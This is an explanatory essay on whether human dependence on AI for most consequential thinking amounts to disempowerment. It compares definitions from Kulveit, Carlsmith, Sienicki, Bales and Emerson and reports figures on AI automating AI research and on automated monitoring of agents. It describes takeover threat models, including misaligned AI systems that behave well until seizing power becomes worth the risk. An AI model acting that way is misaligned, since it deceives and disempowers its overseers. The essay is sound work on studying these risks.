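# Does human survival with dependence on AI for most consequential thinking count as disempowerment?

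## The scenario and the question it raises

Human disempowerment is a possible result of artificial intelligence (AI) in which people lose the ability to command resources or to influence what happens to them. It differs from human extinction because people could survive it, possibly in comfort. Much of the writing on the dangers of AI describes a sudden loss of power, in which an AI system deceives the people who run it and then takes over. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower route that requires no takeover. In this scenario, firms, governments and private citizens hand one kind of work after another to AI systems that do it better, until people have little influence over the outcome.

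The slow route is harder to judge than a coup, after which people know that they have lost. After fifty years of sensible delegation to AI, people may still have their savings, parliaments and courts, and it isn't obvious whether they have lost control of their civilisation or only stopped doing the tedious parts of running it. The answer depends largely on what "control" means. The word covers at least five things, and a society could keep some of them while losing the rest: being needed by whoever runs things, deciding, checking the work of others, forming one's own goals, and being able to take back delegated work.

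### The dependent civilisation

An imaginary society, the dependent civilisation, makes the question easier to handle. Its AI systems do nearly all of the *consequential cognition*, meaning the thinking that determines designs, discoveries, public decisions and how systems are run, on a scale that affects many people. This includes planning a city's water supply but not planning a wedding.

Suppose a region in this society wants a bridge. AI systems study the traffic, pick the site, calculate the loads, choose the steel and direct the machines that build it, and other AI systems inspect the result. The regional assembly voted to have a bridge and chose among three designs based on pictures and prices, and an official signed the permit.

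Medicine works similarly. AI systems propose a molecule, design the trial, analyse the data and write the application for approval. Human volunteers take the drug and describe how they feel. A board of human doctors has the legal power to refuse the application. Its members read a summary, ask the AI systems some questions and approve it.

People have even less to do in running the power grid, since supply and demand have to match from one second to the next. AI systems buy the power, schedule the repairs and decide which users to cut off in an emergency. A human operator sits in the control room with the legal right to overrule them.

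The national budget is the most political of the four cases, and the one in which people do the most. AI systems forecast the revenue, estimate the cost of every programme and draft the text. Elected members then debate it for weeks, change some lines and vote. Kulveit and colleagues imagine similar governments, in which politicians formally make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what the existing law is.

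Outside these moments of voting and signing, people bring up children, play football, write songs, argue about politics and collect dividends. Some of them study engineering because they enjoy it. The features that matter for the argument are these:

1. People are healthy and rich.
2. They hold the vote, the legal ownership of land, firms and AI systems, and a legal veto over what the AI systems do.
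3. AI systems do nearly all the consequential cognition, including much of the checking of other AI systems.
4. People depend on this arrangement, in the sense that they need it and could not replace it at a bearable cost.
5. No AI system has rebelled, and as far as anyone can tell they all follow their instructions.

The description includes comfortable people and obedient AI systems because the case would be too easy without them. A starving population under hostile machines has lost power on anyone's definition. The description leaves open, among other things, whether people would notice if an AI system stopped following instructions, whether the veto would still work if somebody used it, and where voters' wishes come from when AI systems write most of what they read. Changing any one of these may change whether the scenario counts as disempowerment, even if people's wealth and the laws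 stay the same.

### Dependence, disempowerment and catastrophe

Discussions of this kind of future tend to fold three claims into one. One claim is that people depend on AI. Another is that they have lost power. The gravest is that the result is an existential catastrophe, which means the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of humanity's long-term potential. (Extinction is only one way for that to happen.)

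A hypothetical small island can show how dependence differs from disempowerment. An AI system balances the island's electricity grid, which none of the ten thousand islanders could do by hand, so they depend on AI for their electricity. But the island council chooses which districts go dark first in a shortage, the system carries out that choice, and three other suppliers would take over the contract within a month. It is hard to name any power the islanders have lost, and they are about as free as the people of a town that depends on its water engineers.

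Now suppose that the other suppliers have gone out of business, and that the last few times the council changed the system's list of districts, the whole island lost power. The council still votes on the list every winter but always passes it unchanged. The islanders' wishes no longer affect whose lights go out. That looks like disempowerment, at least over electricity. It is nowhere near an existential catastrophe, because it affects only one island and a cable from the mainland could end it.

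People can also be disempowered without being dependent. A conquered people who grow their own food may need nothing from the occupying army and still have no say in how they live. Dependence is one possible cause of disempowerment, but showing that people depend on AI is not enough to establish that they are disempowered.

Scaling the island up to the whole world and making the arrangement permanent removes the easy reasons for denying that it is a catastrophe, but doesn't settle the matter. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, allows that some versions could look like a utopia, with people flourishing in a society that benevolent AI systems manage and fundamentally control. Humanity might even decide one day to leave the future to AI systems that it regards as worthy descendants. The profile is concerned with an accidental handover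 that few people would endorse. Kulveit and colleagues are more worried about the comfortable versions. They hold that even if nobody's quality of life falls, people would lose the ability to direct economic resources toward goals they choose, and that this alone would be an enormous loss of human potential.

This disagreement is mostly about value. Two people could accept every fact about the dependent civilisation, agree that its citizens have lost power, and still disagree about whether anything terrible has happened. Whether the citizens have lost power is easier to answer, because it concerns what people can bring about.

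### Earlier versions of the idea

The scenario's literary ancestor is E. M. Forster's short story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live in comfort on what a vast machine provides, until it breaks down. Much of the story's force comes from that breakdown. In the dependent civilisation, the grid stays up and the drugs work, so the remaining question is who is in charge while everything goes well.

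Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, named this worry *enfeeblement* and listed it among eight speculative hazards, alongside weaponisation and deception. They say it can occur when people delegate more and more important functions to machines and know-how erodes as a result. Humanity then loses the ability to govern itself and becomes completely dependent on machines, which they compare to the film *WALL-E*. In their account, as AI makes more kinds of work faster and cheaper, competition may lead organisations to give up control voluntarily. Displaced workers then find it hard to get back into the industry, and later generations have little reason to learn the skills.

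The treatment is short and offers a plausible mechanism, but little evidence that it operates. It also shows how easily the three claims merge. In a list of things that contribute to existential risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika treat the loss of self-government and complete dependence as parts of a single condition. The islanders with three spare suppliers would be a counterexample, if such a case can last.

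In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, described a version of the scenario in which people don't have to become less capable. In *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, the spoken edition of a blog she and Kelsey Piper had started, she set out to think ahead to a future in which AI makes all the most important decisions. She calls this the obsolescence regime, in which nobody can compete without relying on AI. A general in that world may be as shrewd as any in history, but he still has to let AI systems plan the campaign because the opposing general does. Another post on Planned Obsolescence concluded that developers should pause before training a model powerful enough to make people obsolete altogether.

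CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* tells the same story with an imaginary maker of hammers. The owner knows his workers and their families and would rather not lay anyone off. But his competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and cheaper, customers want the cheapest hammer, and he must do the same or close. He never wants to hand over his factory, and each of his decisions is reasonable. 80,000 Hours describes a later stage of such a process, when a company's board tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems and the share price collapses because the AI systems had the better strategy. The board still has the legal right to change direction, but the company can't afford it.

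The obsolescence regime shifts attention from what people can do to what they would lose by doing it. This describes the dependent civilisation better than enfeeblement does, because its people may be well educated and capable of refusing to rely on AI. It leaves open whether everyone could refuse together when no single firm or country can refuse alone. The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues then extended the argument to whole institutions, arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people's labour and thought.

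### How far delegation has gone

The best-documented case of delegation so far is at Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes a growing share of AI development passing to AI systems, but states that a system able to design its own successor without people does not yet exist. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026, and that the company's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

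A broader measure followed in September. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic used internal records such as Slack messages to grade its AI research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5. OpenAI, a rival developer, also aims to build an automated AI researcher, according to its *Research acceleration* (2026).

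Software research inside an AI company is probably close to the extreme of delegation to AI. Delegation elsewhere is less consistent and harder to quantify. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes AI gradually changing American government, for example in the administration of public services, largely without the public's notice or consent.

Anthropic also reported these figures itself, and it sells the product they describe. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) notes that the company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it with access comparable to that of its own staff, which should help. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and asked for larger samples and finer-grained answers in the company's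 staff surveys. On the report's original evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk from such automation was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Even perfectly accurate figures of this kind would measure work done rather than control lost. The code figures show that AI can do a large share of the work while people do as much as before. If people wrote all of Anthropic's code before 2025 and output is now about eight times as large, people write 1.6 times as much as before if Claude writes 80% of the code, and 0.8 times as much if it writes 90%. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, warned that eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming the new code is as good as the old, he still estimated from his models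 that a researcher's output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues disagree.

The index of AI-led work is also limited because AL4 includes human supervision by definition, but the index doesn't measure how thorough that supervision is. Two laboratories could both report 26% even if engineers at the first choose the projects, read the results and sometimes reject them, while engineers at the second approve everything because there is too much to read. Only the engineers at the first could be said to run their laboratory.

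Facts about who reviews what are more informative. In June, human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so people were still reading enough of the code to slow things down. The August figures in Mint describe mostly automated review. About 30,000 AI agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor examined more than a billion of their decisions during the month and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system, which reviews actions afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review and passed about 50 of them to people. Fifty could be plenty if the filters are good, but we can't tell whether they are from that number alone.

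Anthropic treats how much of the work people do as separable from whether they direct it. The Decoder reported that in one of Anthropic's scenarios for the coming years, efficiency keeps rising while people keep control of direction, and a company of 100 people does what once took 10,000 or even 100,000. At the old pace, those 100 people would supply 1 percent or 0.1 percent of the work. Anthropic counts this as a future in which people are still in control. That may be right, but it depends on what the 100 people can decide, check and undo, which can't be inferred from their share of the work.

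## What counts as disempowerment

Writers on AI risk use "disempowerment" for several different conditions. A civilisation that depends on AI for most of its consequential thinking meets some of their definitions but not others, so part of the disagreement about such a future is over what the word means. But the definitions also describe different dangers, and a society that guards against one could still suffer another.

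The rough definition used so far follows Kulveit and colleagues, who call people disempowered when they are unable to "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". It is the broadest of the definitions, and applying it depends mostly on what "meaningfully" means. The regional assembly in the dependent civilisation commanded resources when it voted for a bridge, and it influenced an outcome when it picked one of three designs. But if the designs differed only in looks and the region would have got a bridge however the assembly voted, its members are like the politicians Kulveit and colleagues imagine, whose decisions are only formally their own. If a vote against the bridge would have stopped it, the members still have some power, at least over whether bridges are built.

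The definition sets no threshold. A population that can stop a bridge from being built but can't change the tax system has lost some influence and kept some, and people can reasonably disagree about when to call it disempowered.

### A smaller share of a larger economy

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. In the relative form, wages fall towards zero as a share of national income, and people live on dividends, state payments or a basic income. AI systems make more and more economic decisions. Eventually, almost all economic activity could go into things like vast computing facilities that serve no human purpose, while measured growth stays high throughout.

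Kulveit and colleagues compare a possible future for human culture to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, but whose cultures are marginal within the states around them. Human culture could flourish in the same way while AI systems produce and select most of what spreads. The researchers don't think this is obviously bad in itself, but they worry that people would be much less able to steer culture.

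People's share of the economy can fall while the amount they direct rises. Suppose people direct all of an economy that produces 100 units a year. AI then makes the economy a thousand times larger, and people's share falls to 1%. They now direct 1,000 units a year, and AI systems direct the other 99,000. People have lost almost all of their share, but they direct ten times as much as before and could build ten times as many hospitals, if hospitals still cost the same.

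Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *power-to* from *power-over*. *Power-to* is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and many parties can gain it at once. For example, when a researcher cures cancer, the researcher becomes rich and the patients become healthy. *Power-over* is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. An AI system that gains power-to doesn't automatically take any from people, so anyone arguing that it disempowers them has to explain how its gain leads to their loss.

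Kulveit and colleagues call even a comfortable relative loss an enormous loss of human potential because they compare what people direct with what they might have directed, rather than with what they had before. In the example, 99% of what the civilisation can do goes to ends that people did not choose. Similarly, an heiress whose trustee spends 99% of a vast estate on himself has lost a great deal, even if the remainder makes her richer than her parents. Their argument assumes that people could have had the larger economy and kept control of it. If the growth happens only because AI systems run things without people, the realistic alternative may be an economy of 100 or 300 units, in which case people have gained.

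A more practical reason to care about shares is that a relative loss can turn into an absolute one. Some things are scarce, so people with ten times their old income can still lose a bidding war for land, energy or raw materials against AI systems that spend 99 times as much as they do. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world in which entertainment and pleasant drugs are cheap while some necessities have become unaffordable. They also suggest that markets might stop maintaining the supply chains people need to survive, because people would be such minor customers.

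The dependent civilisation has not reached that point, since its people are healthy and rich. Whether they have suffered a relative loss depends on whether their share of the economy is measured by ownership or by decisions. They own all the land, firms and AI systems, so their share by ownership is 100%. Their share by decisions is close to zero, because AI systems make nearly all the detailed decisions about how to use that property. Owners have a large share in any useful sense if they can redirect the property, but not if they can only collect the dividend.

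Kulveit and colleagues apply their own distinction inconsistently at one point. Under absolute disempowerment they also include people who can no longer take part in economic decisions at any level, and they compare them to cattle on an industrial farm, which get food and shelter from systems they neither understand nor influence. Since those cattle have their basic needs met, it is clearer to keep "absolute" for people who lack necessities and to describe the cattle as having lost all influence.

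### A veto that nobody uses

The board of doctors in the dependent civilisation has a legal veto over new medicines. Suppose it has considered 4,000 applications and refused none. If a refusal would keep a drug off the market, the board has the capacity to control which medicines people take. But it has not affected outcomes, since patients have received the same drugs they would have received without it.

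Definitions of power and disempowerment differ in whether they concern capacities or outcomes. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) relates people's power to their ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines people's conversations with AI assistants, defines a "situational" disempowerment that concerns outcomes and can occur while a person's capacities are intact.

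Someone judging by outcomes can ask whether people get what they want, or whether they get it *because* they want it. Kulveit and colleagues separate these questions by calling an institution aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, and calling people disempowered when they can't influence it. A good boarding kennel, for example, satisfies most of what a dog wants, but the dog has no influence over it. If only satisfaction counted, the citizens of the dependent civilisation could never be disempowered while they were content.

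Capacity is also hard to judge, because people may not be able to use a legal right in practice. We would expect the 4,000 approvals from a board that understood and agreed with every application, but also from one whose members could not recognise a bad drug. The useful evidence comes from occasions when people wanted something different from what the AI systems proposed. On the island in the earlier example, the whole island lost power when the council changed the list of districts. That is much stronger evidence of who controls the grid than the winters when the council changed nothing.

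Capacity therefore seems the better basis for a definition, provided it means what would actually happen if people tried. The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* also points out that heavy use of AI does not settle whether people are disempowered.

### Temporary and permanent loss

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a much stricter definition. It treats permanent human disempowerment as one of three extreme outcomes, alongside extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Permanent disempowerment requires that humanity has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone does not meet this definition, nor does temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control.

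Their standard for meaningful influence is fairly undemanding. People must be able in practice, through suitable institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. They don't have to supervise every action or understand every part of the infrastructure.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe the state of a civilisation with three variables:

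$$(S_{\text{bio}},\; C_{\text{civ}},\; H_{\text{agency}})$$

$S_{\text{bio}}$ is biological survival. $C_{\text{civ}}$ is civilisational capacity (the organisation, technology, economy and institutions that keep a global civilisation going). $H_{\text{agency}}$ is human agency, which runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence, to 1, where their influence is strong. The AI-dependent civilisation does well on survival and capacity, so any argument that it is disempowered has to be based on agency.

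Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the agency scale is uncalibrated. It has a direction but no units or universal threshold, and it doesn't specify which decisions people must be able to contest. Scoring one society 0.3 and another 0.6 would not show that people in the second have twice the influence.

They also separate the amount of agency people have now from the chance that they will avoid losing it for good. They write this chance as

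$$Q_{\text{agency}} = P(E_{\text{agency}}^{c} \mid F)$$

where $F$ is some hazardous process involving AI, $E_{\text{agency}}$ is the permanent loss of meaningful agency, and the superscript $c$ means that this loss does not happen. The two quantities can move separately. Imagine a country that has handed its whole government to AI systems for a five-year emergency, with trained officials standing by and a tested procedure for ending the arrangement. Its citizens have little agency today and a good chance of getting it back. Its neighbour still makes most of its own decisions, but it is closing its engineering schools and signing contracts that it can never cancel. Agency there is high and the outlook is poor. Neither country has reached permanent disempowerment, and a low estimate of $Q_{\text{agency}}$ would not prove that it had. That would take an account of why no realistic way back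 remains.

The people of the dependent civilisation could not replace their AI systems without unbearable losses, but this doesn't show that the civilisation meets the condition about restoration, because people can regain influence without taking back the work. The passengers on a chartered plane can't fly it, but they can tell the pilot to land somewhere else. If the assembly could rewrite the objectives that AI systems follow when they plan bridges, it could recover its influence over bridges without any member learning to calculate a load. The description of the dependent civilisation doesn't specify whether such a change would work, so it doesn't establish permanent disempowerment.

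Requiring permanence makes sense for a claim about humanity's entire future, but less sense for judging whether people have power today. A prisoner serving ten years has lost a great deal of power even though the sentence will end. The citizens of the dependent civilisation might also never be able to confirm that their loss was permanent, since even after a century of failed vetoes the next one could succeed. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about collapse, where failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible. Whether people have lost influence and whether they could get it back are better treated as separate questions. Kulveit and colleagues roughly do this. Their definition describes a present inability, and they argue as a further step that the loss would be effectively irreversible.

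### Power that people give away

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) considers a narrower case, in which AI systems disempower humanity by seeking power. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. They also make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people. In Carlsmith's argument, flaws in their objectives lead some of them to seek power in ways nobody intended. Their combined efforts permanently disempower roughly all of humanity, which he considers an existential catastrophe.

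Humans could be disempowered without any single AI system taking control. Carlsmith compares the human position to that of chimpanzees, who are disempowered relative to humans even though no one person or institution rules the world. His criterion is whether people have been left out of power, and many AI systems that compete and bargain with one another could exclude them as thoroughly as one dictator could.

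Carlsmith's argument does not cover a deliberate handover of power. He limits its final premise to disempowerment that is permanent and *unintentional*, and says he isn't assuming that people should always keep power. He allows that sharing it with AI systems may turn out to be the right path, provided that people choose it on purpose and with full knowledge of what they are doing. Treating a chosen handover as a different problem doesn't imply that people who hand over power still have it.

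In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz also uses "disempowerment" for cases where people choose to give up power. He discusses accepting disempowerment, planning for it and trying to make the result good for people, although he thinks the chances look especially terrible if the loss is unintentional. His usage seems more natural than limiting the word to involuntary loss, since someone who signs away a house no longer has it, even if signing was wise. Consent may change whether the loss is bad, but that is a separate question from whether it counts as disempowerment.

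A civilisation that depends on AI for most of its consequential thinking is not a clear example of a handover, since nothing in its description suggests that anyone chose the arrangement as a whole. Carlsmith's standard of a choice made with full knowledge is high, and many separate purchasing decisions don't meet it.

The dependent civilisation falls outside his argument for a different reason: no AI system in it appears to have sought power. But Carlsmith also points out that misaligned systems with long-term objectives might behave well long after deployment, until an open attempt at power became worth the risk. The dependent civilisation is an early stage of his scenario only if the systems that run its grid are misaligned in this way, and its citizens may have no way to tell whether they are. Kulveit and colleagues' definition is easier to apply here because it concerns people's influence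 and doesn't require anyone to know the AI systems' objectives.

### Catastrophe without extinction

The idea that people could survive an existential catastrophe is older than the debate about gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki cite the philosophers Nick Bostrom (2002) and Toby Ord (2020) for it. The definition given earlier, in terms of lost potential, combines Bostrom's and Ord's.

The answer then depends on what "potential" means, which Ord deliberately left imprecise. Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in a note. If we measure potential by the best future still open, people could lose all influence forever without any loss of potential. A wonderful future is still open under a totalitarian regime because the regime could choose it, even if it almost certainly never will. The same is true of a world that AI systems control.

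Carlsmith loosely defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures that civilisation could realistically reach. Defining it as a large fall in the expected value of the future would take probabilities into account, but bad news could then count as a catastrophe even if nothing had happened. For example, if astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had thought, the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe.

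On that version, the dependent civilisation could be disempowered without this being a catastrophe. If its AI systems would reliably produce a splendid future, people's loss of influence is much less bad. Carlsmith accepts this in principle, but he is sceptical of one popular reason for expecting such a future, which is that all sufficiently intelligent systems will converge on good objectives because those objectives are right. Ord's definition also counts any new moral agents that people create as part of "humanity". If AI systems are such agents, a future in which they flourish might preserve some of humanity's potential even if people no longer direct that future.

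Sienicki and Sienicki accept that classifying a loss of agency as existential requires value judgements. They count a loss as existential only if it is extensive and permanent enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and judging whether a loss meets that standard means deciding which forms of influence matter and whose interests count.

### Ten people in control

All these definitions refer to "humans" or "humanity" without making clear whether a few people or most people must have power. Suppose that the AI systems of the dependent civilisation obey ten people. The ten decide what to build and research, they understand the plans well enough to reject some, and the systems change course when they do. The other eight billion people are comfortable and still vote, but the ten ignore the results.

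If a small group uses AI to seize power, humanity as a species has not lost control, because human beings still choose the direction of civilisation. Bales uses the word *disenfranchisement* for humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation, and on his definition even a human dictator's whims would count as human influence. He lists this kind of takeover as a separate form of disempowerment, which affects everyone outside the group.

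The society scores at opposite ends of the agency scale depending on how one reads $H_{\text{agency}}$. It scores 1 if $H_{\text{agency}}$ measures whether any humans effectively steer civilisation, but ten divided by eight billion, or 0.00000000125, if it measures the fraction of people who have a real say. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their scale leaves the distribution of influence among people unresolved.

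The example fits Carlsmith's phrase for the victims, "roughly all of humanity", because it excludes only ten of eight billion people. But his argument is about people losing power to misaligned AI systems, and the systems in the example do what the ten want. Kulveit and colleagues observe that existing debate often focuses on power concentrating in a small group of people, and they add the possibility that AI systems gain a great deal of power at people's expense. By their definition, nearly every individual under the ten is disempowered, but humanity as a single body is not.

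Daily life for one of the eight billion may be much the same whether ten people or a network of AI systems ignores the vote. The difference matters more for what anyone can do about it, because the ten can quarrel, change their minds or die, and other people might persuade them to share power. A rule that AI systems must always obey their legal owners would help stop power passing to AI systems, but if the ten were the owners, it would do nothing for the eight billion and might even entrench the ten.

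Now suppose the ten find the AI systems' proposals always better than their own and gradually stop rejecting them. After some years they can no longer follow the plans, and the systems no longer respond when one of them objects. Humanity has then lost control, and the other eight billion, who never had any influence, would have no reason to notice. "Concentration of power" is a good name for the ten's rule while they still have control, and "the disempowerment of humanity" can refer to the condition in which no human group has effective influence.

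The table applies each definition to the dependent civilisation as first described, and then to the version in which ten people have real control.

| Definition | Verdict on the dependent civilisation | What the verdict turns on | With ten people in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues: unable to command resources or influence outcomes | Undecided | Whether votes, ownership and vetoes change what AI systems do | Yes for nearly every individual, no for humanity as a whole |
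| Kulveit and colleagues: relative disempowerment | Yes by share of decisions, no by share of ownership | Whether owners can redirect what they own | Yes for nearly everyone, whose share has gone to the ten |
| Kulveit and colleagues: absolute disempowerment, in the sense of lacking necessities | No | People are healthy and rich | No, while the ten keep everyone comfortable |
| Sienicki and Sienicki: permanent disempowerment | Not established | Whether a realistic way to regain influence remains | Unresolved, because the agency scale ignores distribution |
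| Carlsmith: disempowerment by power-seeking AI | No, as far as anyone can tell | Whether AI systems have sought power against people's intentions | No, because the AI systems obey the ten |
| Bales: disenfranchisement of humanity | Undecided | Whether any humans at all shape civilisation's direction | No |
| Bostrom and Ord: existential catastrophe | Undecided | Whether the loss is permanent, and how much of the future's value depends on people directing it | Possible, if the ten's rule is permanent and closes off most good futures |

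## Depending on people and depending on AI

In a civilisation that depends on AI for most of its thinking, nobody could design bridges or drugs without help, but few people today could either. A patient takes pills on the advice of a doctor, who relies on chemists, who rely on instruments they couldn't build. Everyone already depends on other people's knowledge, and we don't usually conclude that everyone is disempowered. If people can depend on human experts and still be in control, getting the same knowledge from AI systems may make no important difference.

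### Relying on experts

Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that refusing to think for oneself is sometimes rational. For example, he believed the physics of relativity was correct, although he lacked the mathematics to read the books that support it. He considered such a belief reasonable if the believer has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons for it. He argued that a person who tried to check everything would run out of time and end up with crude, untested beliefs. Laypeople can raise objections with an expert, but Hardwig thought they should usually let the expert judge whether those objections are good.

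Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors. Building the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The team measured 300,000 candidates to find 47 events involving charmed particles. Many of the 99 would not have known how a given number in the article was calculated. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to physical theory that their result might require. If people were disempowered whenever they depended on thinking they couldn't do themselves, these physicists would have been disempowered in their own experiment, which seems absurd.

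Laypeople also have some protection against experts. Hardwig allows them to stop deferring when they have reason to think an expert is biased, lying or covering up for colleagues. He adds that such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. *Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) gives the AIDS activist group ACT-UP as an example of how people without credentials can occasionally challenge experts successfully on highly technical questions, though probably only with a lot of organisation and in a very narrow area.

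Every part of the physicists' experiment had at least one team member who understood it, so Hardwig suggests we might say the community knew the result even if no individual did. In the dependent civilisation, however, there may be parts of a bridge design that no person understands. This makes errors harder for people to find, but it doesn't show that people have lost power over the bridge, because people can have power over experts without understanding their work.

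### Control over help

The independent living movement, a political movement of disabled people, defines independence as control over the assistance one gets, and rejects the idea that independence means doing things unaided.

A woman who can't wash or dress without help might employ an assistant, decide when to get up and what to wear, and be able to hire someone else if the arrangement goes badly. A man in a care home might be able to dress himself, but the staff decide when he goes to bed and whether he can go out. She needs more help than he does, but she is more independent by the movement's definition. By the same standard, it doesn't matter how much of the thinking AI systems do for the dependent civilisation, as long as people control what the systems do.

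The woman has control partly because her assistant needs the wages and other assistants are available, which the definition doesn't explain. Suppose the country had only one assistant, who needed no money and whom nobody could dismiss. The assistant might still follow her instructions exactly, out of kindness, but she could do nothing if the assistant stopped.

This suggests a reply to the objection that everyone already depends on experts. Dependence among people is mostly mutual. A patient needs a surgeon, but the surgeon needs patients, and also farmers, electricians and the people who sterilise the instruments. Each of them could make trouble for the others by staying at home. In the dependent civilisation, people need the work AI systems do, but the firms and governments that rely on that work need very little from people.

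### Power as other people's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on this idea. In *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), he objected to calling a person "powerful" without saying over whom, since the same person may dominate one neighbour and obey another. He treated power as a feature of a relationship between two parties, A and B, each either a person or a group.

On his definition, A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants the things that B can provide. It falls with how easily A can get them elsewhere, taking into account what the alternatives cost. A's power over B is the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome. Emerson's central claim is that one party's power equals the other's dependence:

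$$P_{ab} = D_{ba} \qquad\qquad P_{ba} = D_{ab}$$

Here $P_{ab}$ is A's power over B, and $D_{ba}$ is B's dependence on A. The difference $P_{ab} - P_{ba}$ is A's *power advantage*. When two parties depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each can still have a great deal of power over the other, as with two business partners who would both be ruined by a split.

Emerson illustrates the theory with two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with. They take turns choosing the game, because either could spoil the fun by walking off. Then a third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with A but not with B. Because A now has someone else to play with, Emerson predicts that A will slowly come to dominate B, and that this can happen without any of the children understanding why.

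If A is an employer or a government, B is its workers or citizens, and the new child is AI, the example shows how people could lose power to a perfectly obedient technology. The AI only has to give A an alternative to B. It doesn't have to want anything from B or even know that B exists. A doesn't need to be malicious either, since A just gets used to hearing "yes" more often.

Emerson lists four ways the balance can recover. B can want less from A, or find alternatives to A, as the islanders did when they had three other suppliers of grid management. B can also give A a reason to want more from B. Emerson's main example is status, which is easy to give and which many people value highly. This option may survive automation as long as humans run firms and governments, since a president may want citizens' admiration even if the state needs nothing else from them. Finally, the weaker parties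 can join forces so that A has no alternative to them, as workers do when they form a union. Even a union of every worker in the world would not achieve this if employers could replace them all with AI.

The theory also gives a reason not to treat contentment as strong evidence of a balanced relationship. In what Emerson calls *cost reduction*, the weaker party's values change so that giving in hurts less. The relationship becomes more comfortable and may last longer, but it can be as unequal as before. People who are happy with AI systems' decisions could be in a balanced relationship or could have adapted to an unbalanced one.

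Emerson's equations are more a definition than a measured law. He leaves experiments to establish how wants and alternatives combine, and he drew most directly on research into small groups. His notion of dependence is also broad enough to include a parent's love for a child. We therefore can't conclude from the equations that a government that stops needing its citizens' taxes will treat them badly, because it might want their welfare for other reasons. That conclusion also requires evidence that institutions serve people mainly because they depend on them.

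### From lost need to lost influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the deliberate ways people steer institutions, such as voting and boycotts, from a less obvious pressure that institutions face because they need human labour and thought. They think this less obvious pressure matters more, and that we tend to overlook it because no society has ever been without it.

Their argument about the economy starts with how easy it is to buy a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas make this possible, mostly for their own benefit, because coffee drinkers can pay them. Most people have money because they can do useful work. In the United States, labour has earned around 60% of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI does the work instead, most people stop earning wages. Unless governments or owners replace that income, people spend less,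 and firms have less reason to produce what people want.

Earlier machines didn't have this effect, in their view, because they took over narrow tasks and left people to move into more complex ones. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate. AI could eventually do both. The change might look good at first. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economists' simulations, wages grow while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages during the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against the argument, which makes it harder to test while there is still time to act on it.

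A simple sum shows what workers would lose besides income. Suppose that labour earns 60% of output and that 30% of workers go on strike. The strike withholds roughly

$$0.60 \times 0.30 = 0.18$$

or 18% of output. If labour's share falls to 5%, the same strike withholds

$$0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$$

or 1.5%. Even if every worker joined, the strike would withhold only 5%.

The sum assumes that pay measures what workers contribute, that the strikers earn average wages, that nobody covers for them and that everyone else carries on as normal. The last assumption is often false. Air traffic controllers earn a tiny share of national income but can ground a country's planes. If AI systems did everything except a few essential tasks, the people doing those tasks could have leverage far out of proportion to their pay.

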